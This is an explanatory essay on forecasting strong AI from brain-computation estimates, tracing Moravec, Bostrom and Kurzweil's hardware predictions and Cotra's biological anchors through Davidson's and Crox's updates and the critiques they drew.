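In 2004 Moravec described how his forecast had changed over thirty years. In the early 1970s he worked on stereo vision, and his laboratory's computer was far too slow to do even that in real time. He compared switching operations in the brain and in computer circuits, and estimated that the brain performs about 10^12 a second. AI researchers' machines then performed about 10^6. But the price of a transistor had fallen from $100 in 1950 to one cent in 1970, and Intel had started to make a whole computer on one chip. Moravec thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could link a million such chips in about ten years, for a few billion dollars.

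No such effort began. By the end of the 1970s he was hoping for an effort like that behind the weapons laboratories, which he thought could produce a fast enough supercomputer in about twenty years. By the mid-1980s even that seemed unlikely, and he turned to asking when the hardware would be cheap.

For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec started from the retina, scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10^13 operations a second. The neuron counts in his 1998 paper would give 10^12, so he presumably used different ones for the book. For his next book, *Robot*, he scaled by volume instead and got 10^14. The new target required ten times the speed at a tenth of the price, but he kept roughly the same date because the cost of computing had begun to fall faster.

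| Time of forecast | Brain estimate (operations per second) | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer, with weapons-laboratory effort | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 10^14 | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |
| 2009 | 10^14 | A home computer | 2029 to 2039 |

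The last row comes from a 2009 article by Moravec, which Grace (2015) quotes in a check of hardware prices for AI Impacts. Moravec put home computers at 10,000 MIPS, a ten-thousandth of his brain estimate, and thought another 20 or 30 years would close the gap. A 10,000-fold increase takes 13.3 doublings, so he was assuming one every 18 to 27 months. In 1998 he had observed a doubling every year.

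### Did Moravec predict strong AI by 2010?

Some critics treat Moravec's earliest hardware date as his date for strong AI. In the first scene of Yudkowsky's essay, a fictional dialogue, a character called Moravec predicts in 1988 that strong AI will arrive around 2010, when supercomputers reach 10^13 operations a second. The blogger Scott Alexander also states as fact that Moravec made the 2010 prediction, in an essay copied on the wiki page *Hans Moravec*.

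Several readers of Yudkowsky's essay objected. Paul Christiano thought Yudkowsky had misread a passage about hardware, in which Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10^13 operations a second before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to do so by 2030. Christiano took the book to imply that AI would have large effects somewhere between those dates, with a wide margin of error. Another reader cited the heading "Human equivalence in 40 years" as a forecast of human-level machines by 2028. A third checked the book and found that this date, too, was for computing power. Moravec came closest to dating strong AI when he suggested that machines would surpass people in every important way within 50 years.

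Moravec's later writing supports these readers. In 1998 Moravec expected supercomputers to be more than fast enough within a decade. But he thought computers would need about another half century to match people at the abilities hardest for machines, such as social interaction and hand-eye coordination. That puts strong AI near 2048, some forty years after the supercomputers.

Yudkowsky's reading has some basis, because Moravec gave his hardware dates in an account of when human-level robots would arrive. From the mid-1980s, however, he emphasized the dates for cheap computers.

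Yudkowsky also dates supercomputers reaching 10^13 too late, at 2008. By 2004 Virginia Tech had linked 1,100 Macintosh computers, for about $6 million, into a cluster that exceeded 10^13 on a benchmark. Moravec's forecast of a $10 million machine before 2010 therefore came true early and at a lower price.

### Supercomputers and Bostrom's dates

Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which ran at 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. Moravec's brain estimate of 10^14 was about six doublings away. Bostrom expected a machine that fast in 2004 if speed doubled every 12 months, or in 2008 if it doubled every 18 months. He gave 2015 to 2024 for his own, higher estimate. Those years fit his unrounded figure of 2.5 × 10^17, which was 17.3 doublings away. The rounded figure of 10^17 would have given about 2014 to 2022.

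| Year | Machine | Operations per second | Brain estimate exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Virginia Tech cluster | 10^13 | Moravec, 1988 |
| 2005 | Blue Gene/L | 2.6 × 10^14 | Moravec, 1998 |
| 2008 | Roadrunner, the first petaflop machine | 10^15 | Carlsmith's petaflop |
| 2011 | K computer | 10^16 | Kurzweil, 2005 |
| 2018 | Summit | 1.2 × 10^17 | Bostrom, rounded |
| 2020 | Fugaku | 4 × 10^17 | Bostrom, unrounded |
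| 2022 | Frontier, the first exaflop machine | 1.1 × 10^18 | Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking neurons |

Both of Bostrom's ranges were right, although some intermediate milestones came late. In 2000 he reported that IBM was working on Blue Gene, a computer that would exceed 10^15 operations per second and should be ready around 2005. Blue Gene/L reached about a quarter of that speed in 2005.

Bostrom said his dates were for the best experimental supercomputers. He thought AI researchers might wait up to ten years longer for equal power, which for 10^14 means 2014 to 2018. In 2017, Nvidia released the V100, which provides about 10^14 FLOP/s on a single chip.

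In 2008, he saw no major breakthrough in general AI and put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50 per cent, even though hardware had already exceeded Moravec's estimate for the brain.

### AI chips and supercomputers count different operations

The main supercomputer ranking counts operations on 64-bit numbers, which have about sixteen significant digits. Scientists need that precision because small rounding errors can build up and spoil a long simulation. Neural networks can work with much less precise numbers, so AI chips gain speed by using 16, 8 or even 4 bits.

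Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022 that costs roughly $30,000, performs about 10^15 operations a second (one petaflop) on 16-bit numbers but only about a fifteenth as many, 7 × 10^13, on 64-bit numbers. Its successor, the B200, is more than twice as fast at 16 bits but slower at 64 bits. Turchin's two figures for Summit, 200 petaflops and 3 exaflops, also differ by a factor of 15. The first exaflop machine dates from 2018 if low-precision operations count, and from 2022 if they don't.

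The low-precision count may be fairer for comparisons with the brain, since Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough to model a synapse. But a forecaster who extrapolates the 64-bit trend and then checks it against an AI chip's advertised speed gains a factor of 15 or more without any improvement in hardware, which is about four doublings, or four to six years of progress. Advertised speeds are also maximums, and real programs rarely use a chip's full capacity.

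### Kurzweil's thousand-dollar brain

Kurzweil tied his forecasts to how much computing $1,000 would buy. According to the blurb of his 1999 book, reproduced by Book Excerptise, computers would have more memory and computing ability than the brain by 2020, with human-level abilities "not far behind". In *The Singularity*, a talk from the early 2000s, he estimated the brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing in about twenty years, and he expected machines comparable to human intelligence within thirty.

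In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil allowed 10^16 calculations a second for reproducing what the brain does and 10^19 for simulating the fine structure of its cells. He noted that the leading supercomputers had already passed 10^14, the bottom of his range. He expected that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to converse so well that judges cannot tell it from a person. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he still expected AI to exceed human intelligence by the end of the decade.

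Kurzweil's hardware forecast did less well than Bostrom's. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, a personal newsletter, $1,000 should have bought about 10^16 operations a second in 2023 but, on Kurzweil's own data, bought only about a hundredth of that. Kurzweil's recent statements also leave $1,000 of hardware 20 to 75 times too slow for 10^16. In an interview with Science Friday, he gave 135 billion calculations a second per dollar, or 1.35 × 10^14 for $1,000. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, he gave half a trillion per dollar, or 5 × 10^14 for $1,000. Only the second figure fits his claim of a 75-quadrillion-fold improvement since 1939.

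However, *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a review of Kurzweil's 2024 book, reports that he now puts the brain at 10^14 calculations a second, a hundredth of his earlier figure. $1,000 already buys that much computing power, so his hardware forecast was right by his current estimate, although it failed by the one he gave in 2005.

Kurzweil also calculates that a dollar bought 11,200 times as much computing power when he wrote the 2024 book as in 2005, a doubling about every 16 months. If the price of computing power had instead fallen tenfold every 10 to 16 years, as AI Impacts estimated from 2017 figures, the gain over 18 years would have been only 13 to 63 times. Part of the difference probably comes from the choice of machines. The reviewer notes that the last two points on Kurzweil's chart are for Google's TPU, a chip specialized for neural networks that customers can rent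 but not buy, so its purchase price is an estimate.

The RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, comes close to the 10^14 operations a second for $1,000 that Moravec expected in the 2020s. It went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600, or roughly $900 in 1998 dollars, and performs 8.3 × 10^13 operations a second on 32-bit numbers. That price does not include the rest of the computer.

### How much a wrong brain estimate matters

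At the doubling rates Bostrom considered, a thousandfold error in the brain estimate changes the date when computers reach it by only 10 to 15 years. The fastest supercomputers kept to that pace, taking 14 years to get from a petaflop to an exaflop and 13 years from Moravec's estimate of 10^14 to Bostrom's of 10^17.

Part of the growth in supercomputer performance came from bigger budgets. Virginia Tech paid about $6 million for its cluster, while Frontier cost about $600 million. Progress at a fixed price can be much slower, and when it is, the brain estimate matters a great deal.

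Grace estimated that in 2015 an hour of computing at 1 FLOP/s cost about 10^-13 dollars, and that this price was falling tenfold about every four years. She converted Moravec's 10^14 instructions a second to about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which would have cost $3 an hour in 2015. The table uses her prices to show when computing at each brain estimate would cost $100 an hour, her figure for the pay of an expensive human worker. The last column repeats the calculation with the slower fall in prices that AI Impacts later estimated.

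| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Cost per hour in 2015 | $100 an hour, if prices fall tenfold in 4 years | $100 an hour, if prices fall tenfold in 10 to 16 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 3 × 10^13 | $3 | 2009 | Before 2015 |
| Kurzweil, 10^16 | $1,000 | 2019 | 2025 to 2031 |
| Emulation of spiking neurons, 10^18 | $100,000 | 2027 | 2045 to 2063 |
| Emulation of cells' electrical detail, 10^22 | $1 billion | 2043 | 2085 to 2127 |
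| Emulation of metabolism, 10^25 | $1 trillion | 2055 | 2115 to 2175 |

A thousandfold error shifts the arrival of strong AI by 12 years at the faster rate and by 30 to 48 years at the slower rate, which is long enough to move it from one generation's working life to the next. In 2015 Grace knew of no evidence for the slowdown that Moravec had reported in 2009, but the later AI Impacts figures suggest Moravec was right about prices.

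Sandberg and Bostrom had made a similar calculation in 2008, estimating when a project could buy 10^18 FLOP/s for $1 million. Extrapolating from supercomputers gave 2019, and extrapolating from ordinary computers gave 2042. The 2019 date was much too optimistic, since 10^18 operations a second takes about a thousand H100s even at low precision, and those chips cost about $30 million.

### Why did strong AI not follow?

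Grace described two extremes. If the brain relies on simple methods, human-level AI might appear almost as soon as someone has enough hardware and makes a modest effort. If the brain relies on important algorithms that researchers haven't discovered, no affordable amount of hardware will make up for not knowing them. She argued that anyone sure that hardware had passed the human level without human-level AI appearing could rule out the first extreme.

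Nobody can be certain when computers matched the brain, because the brain may need far more than 10^14 operations a second. But computers have now also passed most of the estimates in Carlsmith's range. If those estimates are roughly right, something other than the speed of the best machines held strong AI back.

Software is the obvious candidate. Bostrom guessed that neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles by about 2012, and in 2005 he reported rapid progress in neuroscience but no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. The main inventions behind today's systems came later, with AlexNet in 2012 and the Transformer in 2017, twelve years after Blue Gene/L. Kurzweil also expected the software to come from studying the brain, and called hardware "necessary but not sufficient". AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) points out that he argued knowledge of the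 brain was growing exponentially, but never worked out whether it would grow fast enough to be ready when the hardware was.

Missing software is certainly part of the answer, but researchers may have lacked the software because they had too little computing power to develop it. Moravec called the years from 1960 to 1990 "the long stall". Computers became 100,000 times more powerful over that period, yet AI programs still ran on about 1 MIPS. Funding had shrunk and more research groups shared it, so they used the improvement to buy cheaper machines. A laboratory that might have had a $10 million supercomputer in the mid-1960s had $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. After 1990, the power available to each AI program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read text and recognize speech.

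In 2004, Moravec's robots still had far less computing power than the best machines. Virginia Tech's cluster passed 10^13 operations a second that year, while Seegrid, a company he had co-founded, was building vehicles that steered by sight with about 10^9, which he compared to the brainpower of a guppy. The difference is about 13 doublings, so even if their computing power had doubled every year, his robots would not have reached 10^13 until about 2017.

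Chess programmers had better access to powerful computers because computer companies lent them their best machines for the publicity. Their programs improved steadily from 1956 until Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. This is what we would expect if Moravec's explanation is right, though chess may just benefit more from computing power than other tasks do.

Access to computing power explains much less of the delay after about 2015. By 2020 a laboratory could buy 10^14 FLOP/s for around $10,000. Many researchers had that much, and none of them produced strong AI with it.

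Memory and bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can fetch data, also lagged behind speed. Blue Gene/L had about 32 terabytes of memory, a third of Moravec's estimate for the brain. The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes, or one byte for every 3,500 operations per second, far below the one-to-one ratio that Moravec considered usual. In communication, the best supercomputer of 2015 had only just reached the bottom of the brain's range, which AI Impacts estimated by counting signals at synapses. Blue Gene/L had passed 10^14 operations per second ten years earlier.

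These shortages may account for several years of the delay, but they are unlikely to be its main cause. Engineers can add memory by linking more chips, and neural networks made their greatest advances on chips with very little memory relative to their speed.

The computing power needed for training is a stronger explanation. A computer as fast as the brain would take 20 years to give a brain-like program 20 years of experience. In his early talk, Kurzweil expected to give a human-level machine a 20-year education in a few weeks or days. Finishing in three weeks would require about 350 times the brain's speed, which his $1,000 computer would not have.

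Moravec's factory supercomputer, a thousand times as powerful as the robots it trains, is a better guide. If a robot needs 10^14 operations a second, the factory supercomputer needs 10^17. Summit reached that speed in 2018, so by Moravec's figures, computers fast enough to train the robot arrived 13 years after computers fast enough to run it. This estimate assumes that the program learns as efficiently as a person and that its designers succeed without many failed attempts. Estimates of training compute without those assumptions can be far higher.

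### McCarthy, Moravec and deep learning

Moravec recalled McCarthy joking that AI needed two Newtons and three Einsteins rather than faster computers. Moravec believed this attitude helped prolong the stall, because researchers who thought their machines should be enough had less reason to demand better ones.

McCarthy thought that a billionfold increase in processing power might not be enough for strong AI. AI researchers in 1976 had about 10^6 operations a second, and Roadrunner reached a billion times that, a petaflop, in 2008. Strong AI did not follow, so his doubt was justified.

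Neural networks were one idea of the time that did benefit enormously from faster computers. In 1964 Kurzweil visited Frank Rosenblatt, whose Perceptron was a neural network with a single layer of artificial neurons. It could recognize printed letters but often failed when their size or typeface changed. Rosenblatt thought more layers would solve the problem, but he died in 1971 before he could test this. By then Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had proved in a 1969 book that single-layer networks could not do certain tasks, and most of the funding had disappeared. Kurzweil argues that networks with many layers remained impractical until the mid-2010s, when computing power and training examples became cheap enough. He calculates that a dollar bought 2.8 billion times as much computing power in 2016 as in 1969.

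Deep learning's success is good evidence for Moravec's view that researchers needed much more computing power. Nobody has made a 1970s computer do what large neural networks do now. By Hernandez and Brown's figures, physical computation also accounted for about four-fifths of the growth in effective compute from 2012 to 2018, measured on a logarithmic scale.

However, how much of the progress is credited to hardware and how much to software depends on the target. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compared Fritz, the program that won the 1995 computer chess championship, with a modern program. Modern algorithms could have won that championship with about a fiftieth of Fritz's computing power, while modern hardware could have won it for less than a thousandth of the cost. By that test, hardware had improved much more than software. But if the target is the 2015 standard of play, software looks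 far more important, because no realistic amount of computing power would get the old algorithms to that level.

Moravec also misjudged who would pay for the computing power. Between 2012 and 2018, the computation used in the largest AI experiments grew 300,000-fold. Better hardware, at one doubling a year, would have produced only a 64-fold increase. Companies supplied most of the growth by buying more chips and running them for longer. Moravec had seen no reason to use a supercomputer to imitate one person. But a trained program can be copied, so the owner of an expensive computer can spread the cost of training over millions of users. That makes the computer worth buying long before a $1,000 machine can match the brain.

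## How much computation would it take to train strong AI?

Estimates of the brain's computation give the computation needed to run strong AI, not to train it, and nobody can measure the training requirement until someone has trained such a system. Some forecasters therefore look for a comparable quantity in nature, such as all the computation a brain performs while a person grows up.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made the most detailed estimate of this kind. TAI stands for transformative AI. She first estimated how much computation developers would need to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and then when they could afford it. For the training requirement she used six biological anchors:

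- The lifetime anchor is the computation that one human brain performs while its owner grows up and learns. Epoch AI counts this from birth to the age of 32.
- Three neural-network anchors give the cost of training a network about as powerful as the brain, if it learns from short, medium or long stretches of experience.
- The genome anchor gives the cost of training a system that has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.
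- The evolution anchor is the computation that animals' nervous systems have performed over the whole of evolutionary history.

### The neural-network anchors

Cotra gave most weight to the neural-network anchors. She assumed that transformative AI would use about 10^16 FLOP per subjective second (one second of work at a human pace). This is ten times her central estimate for the brain, because she thought the network designs of 2020 were less sophisticated than the brain.

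Cotra then estimated the number of parameters. Existing networks typically perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. She expected a system working at human speed to process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second, since people speak about 2.5 words a second and take about a quarter of a second to react. These ranges imply between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. She centred her estimate on 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses but over 700 times as many as Meta's Llama 3.1-405B.

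The training requirement follows from this formula:

training computation = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the number of FLOP per subjective second and P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of pieces of experience the network must learn from, with K and α chosen to match how the data needs of existing networks grow with their size. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds in each piece, which is roughly how long the system has to work before its trainers can tell whether it did well.

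Cotra used customer service as an example of a short horizon. A call lasts a few minutes, but she thought the effective horizon would be shorter because much of the training would go into learning to write sensible English, which a trainer can judge almost word by word. She thought short-horizon networks could automate or greatly speed up more than 5 per cent of economically valuable work. But transformative AI might need abilities that natural selection shaped over whole generations, in which case each piece of training experience could last several years.

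Cotra considered every horizon from one second to several years plausible, and called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. Her median training requirement ranges from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, depending on the horizon. At 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, 10^31 FLOP is enough for 10^15 seconds of experience, or about 30 million years. The figure is so high because she assumed that the system would need data at the same rate as existing networks, which learn from far more examples than people do.

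### The genome and evolution anchors

The genome anchor assumes that a compact set of instructions can produce a transformative system, as the genome produces a brain. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, explains that training would resemble evolution in structure and would have to produce some critical ability that evolution selected for. The human genome has about three billion base pairs of two bits each, or about 750 million bytes, so this system would have about 400,000 times fewer parameters than Cotra's neural networks. It would need far fewer pieces of experience, but each could be very long.

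In the 10^31 case, if each piece of experience lasts one second, the network learns from about three pieces per parameter. Suppose the genome-sized system also needs three pieces per parameter, but each lasts a human generation, or about 10^9 seconds. It then needs about 2 × 10^9 pieces, so training takes roughly 10^16 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds per piece × (2 × 10^9) pieces = 2 × 10^34 FLOP, which is well inside the range for neural networks.

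Published figures for the evolution anchor differ. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* gives it as 10^41 FLOP and suggests that 1.79 × 10^40 might be a better upper limit. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, gives 10^45. The 10^41 figure is more likely to be Cotra's, because it comes from a paper devoted to that anchor, while Alexander mentions his figure only in passing.

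A total of 10^41 FLOP spread over 500 million years is about 6 × 10^24 FLOP/s, equivalent to six billion human brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each. This total covers only nervous systems. Repeating evolution would also require simulating the environments in which animals lived and competed, which could take many orders of magnitude more computation.

| Anchor | Training computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^24, before any allowance for inefficient learning |
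| Neural network, from short to long horizons | 10^31 to 10^38 |
| Genome | About 2 × 10^34 on the assumptions above |
| Evolution | 10^41, or 10^45 according to Alexander |

Cotra spread 90 per cent of her probability over the six anchors and kept 10 per cent for the chance that all of them are far too low. CeSIA gives the weights of the neural-network anchors as 15 per cent for short horizons, 30 per cent for medium and 20 per cent for long, which leaves 25 per cent for the lifetime, genome and evolution anchors together. Cotra also reduced the probability of the lowest compute requirements.

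### From a requirement to a date

To turn these requirements into dates, Cotra forecast three trends: how much developers would spend on a training run, how much computation a dollar would buy, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the requirement. Multiplying the three trends gives the effective compute a developer could afford each year. If that amount reached 10^31 FLOP in some year, the probability of transformative AI by then would be the share of her distribution at or below 10^31 FLOP.

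To estimate algorithmic progress, she relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's finding that the computation needed to match AlexNet had halved about every 16 months. She also had evidence that the time needed to solve a standard set of linear programming problems on fixed hardware had halved every 13 months over 21 years. Her adviser Paul Christiano thought an older study of six other fields was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

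Cotra chose a slower rate than Hernandez and Brown had found, because researchers can work directly on a narrow test such as image recognition but cannot measure their progress on a system that doesn't exist yet. Halving the computation needed to train transformative AI might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement. According to Alexander, she settled on a gain of about 1.3x a year, which halves the requirement every 2.6 years. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

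*Biological Anchors* (Alexander, 2022) summarises the result of Cotra's report as a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. When Cotra announced the report in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux" and asked readers not to share them widely without the reasoning. By 2022 she had moved her own median estimate to 2040.

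### Training runs have passed one human lifetime

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to compare with actual systems. Thirty-two years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain that performs one petaflop does

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

by that age. OpenAI used about 10^23 FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020, a tenth of a lifetime by this measure, and roughly 3 × 10^25 to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 lifetimes. If the largest training runs have continued to grow by 4x to 5x a year, they would have reached around 3 × 10^27 FLOP by late 2026, although that is an extrapolation and not an estimate for any particular model. There is still no agreement that any system is strong AI.

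One possible explanation is that the brain does much more than 10^15 FLOP/s. At 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range, a lifetime of brain computation comes to 10^26 FLOP, and training Grok 4 took only five times as much. At 10^21 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith considered unlikely, a lifetime comes to 10^30 FLOP, far more than any training run so far.

Developers also use the computation differently than a brain does. A leading language model may need only 10^12 to 10^13 FLOP/s to produce text at about the speed of speech. At that rate, 10^24 FLOP would run the model for 3,000 to 30,000 years, compared with 32 years for a brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s. The model has a much smaller network than a person but reads vastly more. There is no reason to expect two learners to end up with the same abilities just because they used the same total computation.

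Evolution has also shaped a newborn's brain before any learning begins, while a neural network normally starts training with random parameters. Allowing a factor of a thousand for this and for less efficient learning would raise the lifetime anchor to 10^27 FLOP. Grok 4's training used half that much, and the largest runs of 2026 might only recently have passed it. But nothing in biology determines how large the factor should be.

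The training runs of the past few years are good evidence that 10^24 FLOP is not enough with current methods. It might be enough with better ones, because people learn what they know with whatever computation their brains perform. Someone who discovered how the brain learns so much from so little experience might train strong AI with far less computation than Grok 4 used. The lifetime anchor is therefore better evidence about what may be possible than about when strong AI will arrive.

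### Can a count of computation date strong AI?

Yudkowsky rejects the whole approach of forecasting strong AI by matching computers to the brain. He compares it to a forecast based on energy: the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that strong AI should have arrived once engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use power so differently that we can't infer what a computer can do from the fact that it uses as much power as a brain. He thinks the same is true of operations per second and of the number of operations needed to learn something.

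The gap between the anchors supports his argument. If brains and neural networks learned in similar ways, a lifetime of computation should be roughly enough for both. But Cotra's neural-network anchors are between ten million and a hundred trillion times higher than the lifetime anchor. Nearly all of that difference comes from how much data she thought networks would need and how long each piece of experience would last, neither of which comes from biology.

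Yudkowsky also thought Cotra's dates were too late, but he treated this as a separate objection. Many researchers were looking for better ways to build AI, so if the known methods would not be affordable until the 2050s, he expected someone to find a cheaper one first. He didn't offer a precise date of his own. He thought people often foresee an invention correctly but almost never its timing until it is about two years away.

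Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defended the report on different grounds in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful, because a rough model can limit the plausible dates without identifying the right one. He argued that if developers will be able to afford even very wasteful ways of training transformative AI by some year, it will probably arrive by then, or sooner if they find a more efficient method.

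In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Karnofsky also objected that Yudkowsky had made the report sound as if it assumed that transformative AI would come from modern machine learning. As Karnofsky reads it, the report uses modern machine learning to estimate what one costly but conceivable route would require, and inventors may well take another. He treats the result as one piece of evidence among others for estimating when transformative AI will arrive.

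Karnofsky's argument is reasonable for judging whether transformative AI will arrive this century. It is much less useful for judging whether strong AI will arrive before 2030, because an upper limit in the 2050s is compatible with arrival in either 2028 or 2048. The upper limit is also fairly uncertain, because it depends on computation continuing to get cheaper, and Cotra herself thought there was a 10 per cent chance that every anchor was far too low.

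By 2026, Alexander thought Yudkowsky had been partly right. Yudkowsky had expected a new approach to replace deep learning before the 2050s, and none had yet. Alexander thought the largest change, the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, was too small to count. But Yudkowsky's prediction that AI would advance faster than Cotra's model implied now looks right, though apparently because deep learning improved so quickly.

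### Davidson's model

In Cotra's model, strong AI arrives when effective compute crosses a threshold. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson extended the model to the years before the threshold, when less capable systems could already do part of the work. If AI can do some of the tasks in AI research, researchers make faster progress and build better AI, which can do more of the tasks.

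The size of this effect depends on the gap in effective compute between partly useful AI and AI that can do everything. Davidson's best guess was that training a system able to do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one able to do 20 per cent of them, weighted by economic value. A larger gap could give the economy many years of partial automation first, while a smaller one would make that stage very short.

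Alexander reports that the feedback from automation moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. Davidson kept the rest of Cotra's framework, including a very high training requirement. His model's default was 10^36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms.

### Crox's update

In February 2025, John Crox recalculated Davidson's model with newer data. He used Epoch AI's estimates that each year the physical computation used in the largest training runs was growing by 4x to 5x and algorithms were becoming about 3x more efficient. Together, these estimates imply that effective compute was growing about 12x a year, compared with about 2.5x in Davidson's original model.

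Crox also replaced Davidson's training requirement. He judged that the best systems of late 2024 could automate between 1 and 10 per cent of the tasks in AI research, with a central estimate of 2.5 per cent. He estimated that those systems had used about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute, counting improvements in algorithms since 2022. Davidson's model implies that automating all tasks takes about a million times as much compute as automating 1 per cent of them. Since the 2024 systems were already somewhat past 1 per cent, Crox calculated that full automation would need about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, 5,000 times less than Davidson had assumed.

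| Version of Davidson's model | Date of AI that could automate the whole economy |
|---|---|
| Original inputs, according to Crox | About 2040 |
| Faster growth only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |
| Average of Crox's three scenarios | 2030 |

Crox's scenarios range from 2026 to 2035. In the central one, he assumed that growth in computation would slow, because he doubted that companies could keep up the current pace beyond about 2030, when a leading developer's data centres might cost hundreds of billions of dollars. He expected energy to become a serious limit at around 10^29 FLOP of physical computation, and data at around 10^30 FLOP. A requirement as high as 10^36 FLOP would therefore be out of reach for a long time unless algorithms improved enormously.

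Alexander says that Crox got 2030 by putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, but Crox also used a lower training requirement. Without it, the same growth rates give late 2034.

### Checking the growth rates

Alexander reports that Cotra and Davidson both expected effective compute to grow by 3.6x a year, but that it actually grew by 10.7x. He also gives 3.6x as the actual growth in physical computation. The observed figures are consistent, since 3.6x more computation and 3.0x better algorithms multiply to about 10.8x. The 10.7x figure is also close to Crox's 12x, which is based on slightly faster growth in physical computation.

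The predicted 3.6x is more doubtful, at least for Davidson. In his default settings, the share of the world economy spent on chips grows by 19 per cent a year, the share of chips used for training by 55 per cent and the economy by 3 per cent, which together multiply physical computation by 1.9 a year. Better software multiplies this by slightly more than 1.2, giving about 2.3x, and small gains from hardware and population growth bring the total near Crox's figure of 2.5x.

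Alexander describes the gap to AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude, from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP to 10^35. If training compute grows by a factor of g each year, closing that gap takes 12 ÷ log10(g) years, so the choice of growth rate matters a great deal over a gap this large.

| Growth in effective compute | Years to cross twelve orders of magnitude | Date, starting in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5x a year (Crox's figure for Davidson's model) | 30 | 2050 |
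| 3.6x a year (Alexander's predicted figure) | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7x a year (Alexander's observed figure) | 12 | 2032 |
| 12x a year (Crox's observed figure) | 11 | 2031 |

If compute grows 3.6x a year, developers would close the gap about ten years before Cotra's median of 2052. At 2.5x a year, they would close it in 2050, much closer to that median, but the match may be a coincidence. Cotra's median comes from a distribution of compute requirements, and in Davidson's original model growth slows sharply after about 2029, when training reaches the model's cap on its share of the world's chips.

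### One input that moved the date by nine years

Alexander attributes most of Cotra's error to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She and Davidson were close on how much companies would spend and how much computation a dollar would buy. They also left out the trend towards longer training runs, but this omission made a smaller difference.

Over the same twelve orders of magnitude, correcting the rate of algorithmic progress matters more than correcting the growth of physical computation. If effective compute grows by 3.6x a year and algorithms contribute 1.3x of that, physical computation contributes the remaining 2.8x, and the increase takes 22 years. Raising only the algorithmic rate to 3x cuts this to 13 years, while raising only the growth of physical computation to 3.6x cuts it to 18. A tenfold error in the training requirement matters less, moving the date by less than two years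 at 3.6x growth and by about one year at 10.7x.

Two early critics noticed this fragility in the model. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's elaborate calculation amounted to assuming that Moore's law would continue, because exponentially growing computing power eventually meets any requirement, however absurd. Alexander thought this missed the point, since a model can still be useful for estimating when computing power will be sufficient. Nostalgebraist also mentioned briefly that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress rested on very little research, and this criticism turned out to be more important.

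Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, pointed out that Cotra used a probability distribution for the training requirement but single values for other important inputs, such as how fast computing prices would halve, which made the model's range of dates too narrow. A forecaster who thought algorithms might improve by anything from 1.3x to 3x a year would get dates nine years apart for the same anchor. Cotra's distribution put less than a 10 per cent chance on a date as early as the one many forecasters now consider most likely. Hobbhahn also guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed, although he had two more years of data.

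Cotra let readers change her inputs and see the effect, and she said which inputs she trusted least, which is more than most forecasters do. But someone who looked only at the published probabilities would not have known that changing one weakly supported number could move the median so much.

One reader of Alexander's 2026 post suggested, less charitably, that Cotra may have been under social pressure to reach a respectable date. If she had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to compensate. Alexander answered that she had little choice of rate because Hernandez and Brown's study was almost the only one available. The reader replied that she must have had some choice, since she shortened her forecast in 2022 by changing several other inputs. Neither argument settles what influenced her in 2020.

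### Why better inputs do not validate the anchors

The corrected model's date of 2030, which many forecasters now find plausible, is weak evidence that Cotra's anchors were right and only her growth rates were wrong. Crox got that date by replacing the requirement of 10^36 FLOP with one of 2 × 10^32 FLOP, which he worked out from what the systems of 2024 could do, not from her anchors. The new requirement falls within Cotra's range, but that range is wide enough to include almost any requirement that developers could not have met by now.

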